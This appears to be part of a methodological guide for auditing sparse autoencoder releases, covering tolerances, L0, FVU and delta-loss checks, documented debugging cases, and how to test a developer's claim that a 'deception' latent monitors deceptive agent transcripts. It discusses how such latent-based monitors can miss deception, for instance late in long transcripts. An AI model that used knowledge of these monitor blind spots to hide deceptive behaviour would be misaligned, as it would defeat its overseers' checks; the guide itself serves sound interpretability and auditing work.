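A tolerance of one part in 10,000 is reasonable for a float32 dictionary that encodes a stored activation, but it's too strict for a language model in bfloat16, where rounding a single number can change it by about 0.4%. The reviewer can find a suitable tolerance for the model's activation by running the reference text with changes that shouldn't matter, such as another batch size or GPU, and with deliberate mistakes, such as using the neighbouring layer or omitting the start token. If the harmless changes move the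 activation by at most 1.2% and the smallest mistake moves it by 9%, a tolerance of 3% separates them. If the two ranges overlap, the test can't detect that mistake and the reviewer needs another token.

Averages over a corpus also vary with the choice of documents. If the L0 of individual sequences has a standard deviation of 8, the average over 2,048 sequences has a standard error of 8/√2,048, or about 0.18. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.25. The calculation should treat sequences as the independent units, because tokens from the same text resemble each other.

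| Comparison | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| File checksums and token IDs | none |
| Latents from a stored activation, in float32 | one part in 10,000, with changes of selection only next to the cutoff |
| The model's activation | between the harmless changes and the deliberate mistakes |
| Scores on the releaser's exact documents | the spread between correct runs on different hardware |
| Scores on other documents from the same source | about two standard errors of the difference |

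The reviewer should write these limits down before looking at the results, then check that the test can fail. To check this, Bal changes a count by 2, or a continuous score by 1%, and confirms that the comparison rejects the altered file.

### L0 and FVU on the stated text

After confirming on a few vectors that the dictionary loads correctly, the reviewer measures L0 and FVU on the documents listed on the card, with the same context length and excluded tokens. For a TopK dictionary, L0 should be k or slightly below it. A higher value means the dictionary isn't using TopK or the counting code is wrong. Delisle and Tan report a counting mistake in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Their original code counted active latents over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000, which would have given a dictionary with k = 64 an apparent L0 of 68.2. They corrected their results by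 dividing by 1.06496.

The FVU formula is another common source of disagreement. Some code divides each token's squared error by that token's squared distance from the mean and then averages the ratios, instead of dividing the total squared error by the total squared distance. For the four tokens in the report's first table, the ratios are 0.111, 0.059, 0.049 and 0.009, which average 0.057, while the usual formula gives 0.028. A reviewer whose FVU is about twice the published value should try both formulas before suspecting the weights.

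Matching the published L0 helps show that the dictionary is running as its developer intended, but not that the L0 was a good choice. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained dictionaries with L0 values of 5, 11 and 18 on artificial data with 11 active features on average. The dictionary with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. A reviewer could reproduce the L0 of 5 perfectly on a dictionary whose latents are wrong.

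### When the measured L0 differs from the label

Delisle and Tan measured the L0 of 24 dictionaries from the first Gemma Scope, whose folder names include an average L0. One Gemma 2 2B dictionary at layer 12 was labeled 82 and measured 81.5, while one Gemma 2 9B dictionary at layer 9 was labeled 100 and measured 113.9.

The result for layer 12 is good evidence that the dictionary loaded correctly, because missing scaling or thresholds would usually change L0 by much more than 0.5. The result for layer 9 is too far from its label to be a sampling accident. Delisle and Tan used up to 100,000 activations in contexts of 128 tokens, so a full sample has about 780 contexts. Even if the L0 of individual contexts had a standard deviation of 20, the standard error would be only about 0.7.

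But Delisle and Tan used Wikipedia articles in short contexts, whereas Lieberum and colleagues evaluated on sequences of 1,024 tokens and trained on text from the distribution of Gemma 1's pretraining data. A JumpReLU dictionary has no fixed number of active latents, so its L0 can change with the text and the context length. The 14% difference therefore doesn't prove a loading fault.

The other dictionaries make a general fault less likely. Each row below covers four dictionaries with different widths and labels:

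| Model and layer | Difference between measured L0 and label |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | +6.4% to +10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | −0.6% to +2.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | +0.6% to +4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | +13.1% to +18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | −2.5% to +0.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 35 | −0.8% to +1.6% |

In both models the largest excess is at the earliest layer tested, where all four dictionaries show it. If the code had skipped a scaling step for the whole collection, the later layers would probably be wrong too. Early layers may be more sensitive to the kind of text or the length of the context, but these measurements can't separate these two explanations.

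A reference vector for the layer 9 dictionary would settle whether the reviewer loaded it correctly, because the check wouldn't depend on the corpus. Without one, the reviewer can change one condition at a time. They could run the same articles in contexts of 1,024 tokens, then run web text and code at both lengths. If L0 falls to about 100 with the longer contexts, the context length explains the difference. If it stays near 114 in every condition, the reviewer should recheck the hook point, thresholds and weights for that layer.

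The L0 ranges in Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2 are even less useful as a reference. The announcement gives a range of 10 to 20 for "small" dictionaries, but all six that Delisle and Tan tested on Gemma 3 1B had L0 values between 20.1 and 23.6.

### Delta loss

To measure delta loss, the reviewer runs the model three times on the same text. The first run is unmodified. In the second, the code replaces the activation with an identical copy. In the third, it replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction. The first two runs should give the same loss, apart from rounding. If they don't, the replacement code is faulty and the third result is meaningless.

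Releases also normalize the loss in different ways. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses the formula

2 − (loss with reconstruction) / (model's own loss)

whereas SAELens compares the reconstruction with an activation set to zero. In the invented FineWeb-Edu evaluation, the loss rose from 2.613 to 2.684. The formula above gives 0.973. If the loss with zeros were 10, the SAELens method would give 0.990. Both describe a delta loss of 0.071, so a reviewer should convert every score back to the raw losses before comparing them.

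A mismatch in this step can be difficult to explain. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) reported losses between 3.32 and 3.57 with reconstructions from twelve dictionaries, compared with 3.3 for GPT-2 itself. A commenter tested layers 1 and 7 and got a similar L0 but a much higher loss. The commenter thought the bug was equally likely to be in Bloom's code or their own.

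Bloom and the commenter considered padding tokens, the wrong hook, different text and the decoder bias as possible causes. The commenter confirmed that two libraries gave the same activations, but still got a very bad loss for layer 1 on OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had trained on. Bloom then loaded one of the commenter's own dictionaries, got poor scores, and improved them by correcting for a subtracted decoder bias. When he tried more of the commenter's dictionaries, the correction helped with only some of them, so the bias did not fully explain the poor scores.

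Logan Riggs, another researcher, found that the cause was context length. Bloom had used contexts of 128 tokens, and the commenter had used longer ones, on which the dictionaries performed much worse. The commenter reproduced Bloom's results after cutting the contexts to 128 tokens. A dictionary the commenter had trained for Pythia-70M didn't have this problem. One suggested reason is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, while Pythia encodes positions in a way that carries over better to longer texts.

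Delta loss can be large even when everything is loaded correctly. *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, a post from the same year, found that SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than random errors did. A reviewer should therefore compare delta loss with the published value rather than with a guess based on FVU.

### The reviewer's own text

After reproducing the published scores, the reviewer measures L0, FVU and delta loss on the kind of text the safety claim is about. For a claim about deception in long agent transcripts, this means whole transcripts in the model's chat format. Worse scores on this text limit how much an auditor can conclude from the latents, though they don't contradict the release card if its scores were for web text.

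Averages over whole transcripts can hide a failure that starts partway through. If a dictionary was trained on 128-token contexts, only the first 3% or so of a 4,096-token transcript falls within the trained range. The reviewer should score successive blocks of positions separately, including the block that contains the suspicious behaviour. If delta loss is 0.07 in the first block and 1.5 in the last, an inactive latent near the end is weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

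### From symptom to likely cause

Besides Bloom's exchange, another documented case is ShayanShamsi's *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*. This user applied a Gemma Scope dictionary for the base Gemma 2 9B, labelled with an L0 of 68, to the instruction-tuned model. The first token of an 83-token prompt had 5,245 active latents, and the other 82 had between 56 and 155 each. The average is about 167 active latents per token, or 105 without the first token. The user counted only activations above 1, so the true counts are at least this high.

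Google replied that tuned models generally have larger activations, so more latents fire. That could explain the average of 105. Lieberum and colleagues excluded start tokens from training, which could also explain the count at the first token. One prompt is a small sample, and the user would need to run the base model on the same text to measure the effect of tuning.

In the table, "inferred" means that the cause follows from how dictionaries work, without a documented case of that symptom behind it.

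| Symptom | Likely cause | Basis | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU above 1, but normal without a few very large activations | training left those activations out | documented for *Qwen-Scope* by Delisle and Tan | apply several norm cutoffs |
| FVU above 1 on ordinary tokens too | missing scaling or wrong layer | inferred | encode a stored activation, then try neighbouring layers |
| L0 many times the label on most tokens | missing scaling, or ReLU in place of JumpReLU | inferred | compare scores and thresholds with the reference record |
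| L0 about 1.5 times the label on ordinary tokens | tuned model in place of the base model | documented by ShayanShamsi | run the base model on the same text |
| Exactly k latents on every token of a BatchTopK dictionary | the loader applies TopK instead of the fixed threshold | inferred | inspect the loaded architecture |
| Good FVU but large delta loss on long texts | contexts longer than those in training | documented by Bloom | score only the trained length |
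| Good FVU on the scored tokens but large delta loss at any length | the reconstruction also replaces tokens left out of training | documented by Delisle and Tan | keep the model's own activation at those tokens |
| Errors only at the first token | absent or extra start token, or a position left out of training | inferred | compare token IDs, then run with and without the start token |
| Slightly worse FVU and delta loss everywhere | tuned model, neighbouring layer or quantized weights | documented for tuned models, otherwise inferred | compare file hashes, then activations |

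Several causes can produce the same symptom, and the symptoms of a given cause can vary between models. In Delisle and Tan's norm-filter experiment, FVU on all tokens was 6.44 on Gemma 2 2B but 0.32 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.08 on Pythia-1.4B. An FVU below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a norm filter.

A reviewer who suspects that a setting caused poor scores should change only that setting and check whether all the scores recover. They should then repeat the correction on another dictionary from the release. Bloom's decoder-bias correction would have failed this second check.

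### The latent behind the safety claim

The reviewer now tests the claim itself. Bal recommends starting with the fired fraction, the share of concept-containing samples on which the latent is active. Measuring it takes only one pass through the encoder. If the latent never fires on several hundred such samples, it can't work as a monitor for them.

If the claim includes an activation threshold, the reviewer should use that threshold instead of zero. Suppose a developer claims that a "deception" latent exceeds 12 in at least 90% of deceptive transcripts. The reviewer collects 200 new deceptive transcripts and 200 honest ones on similar tasks, and has them labeled by people who can't see the latent's activations. If the latent exceeds 12 in 150 of the deceptive transcripts, its rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%, which contradicts the claim for that kind of transcript. The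 reviewer can use the honest transcripts to measure how often the latent exceeds 12 when there is no deception, which the developer's 90% figure doesn't measure.

To test a causal claim, the reviewer also sets the latent to zero or adds its direction to the activation at the strength given on the card. They should do the same with several other latents that fire about as often and as strongly. If these change the behaviour just as much, the effect isn't specific to the latent in the claim.

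A measured effect of zero can come from a mistake in the test. In an early version of Bal's code, a steering test pushed an activation in the wrong direction, and a ReLU at the output turned the effect into exactly 0. The reviewer should record the sign of each intervention and whether the latent was active beforehand, so that readers can tell such a mistake from a real absence of effect.

A reviewer can try this procedure on the misaligned-persona dictionaries listed under Andy Arditi's name. According to its release notes, SAELens added these Llama and Qwen dictionaries in version 6.12.0, so outsiders can load them with the standard function.

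### Writing the finding

A finding should quote the developer's claim and give the test, the tolerance, the result and one of three verdicts. Each claim should get its own verdict, because a release can have a correct FVU and an incorrect statement about a latent.

| Claim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FVU is 0.112 on the listed documents (invented) | 0.1124, with a tolerance of 0.001 | confirmed |
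| The latent exceeds 12 in at least 90% of deceptive transcripts (invented) | 75% of 200, with a 95% interval of 69% to 81% | contradicted for the transcripts tested |
| The Gemma 2 9B dictionary at layer 9 has an average L0 of 100 | 113.9 on short Wikipedia contexts | not checkable without the evaluation text |

"Confirmed" applies only to the text, model revision and settings used in the test, so the reviewer should write "FVU confirmed on the listed FineWeb-Edu documents" instead of "dictionary confirmed".

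A verdict of "contradicted" requires more evidence. The activation and latents must match the reference record, the test must follow the developer's protocol or cover cases that the claim clearly includes, and the result must be outside the tolerance. If the reviewer can't exclude a loading fault, the verdict should be "not checkable", even if the scores are far apart.

A reviewer who writes "Not checkable" should also name the missing record and explain why it matters. For *Qwen-Scope*, a reviewer could write, "Not checkable, because the norm cutoff is missing and FVU at layer 30 is 0.07 or 0.28 depending on its value." The developer can then fix the problem by publishing the cutoff.

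Before publishing a result that contradicts the developer's, the reviewer should send the developer the code, package versions, token IDs and scores for each sequence. In Bloom's case, the commenter's code and a comparison by context length were enough to explain the difference.
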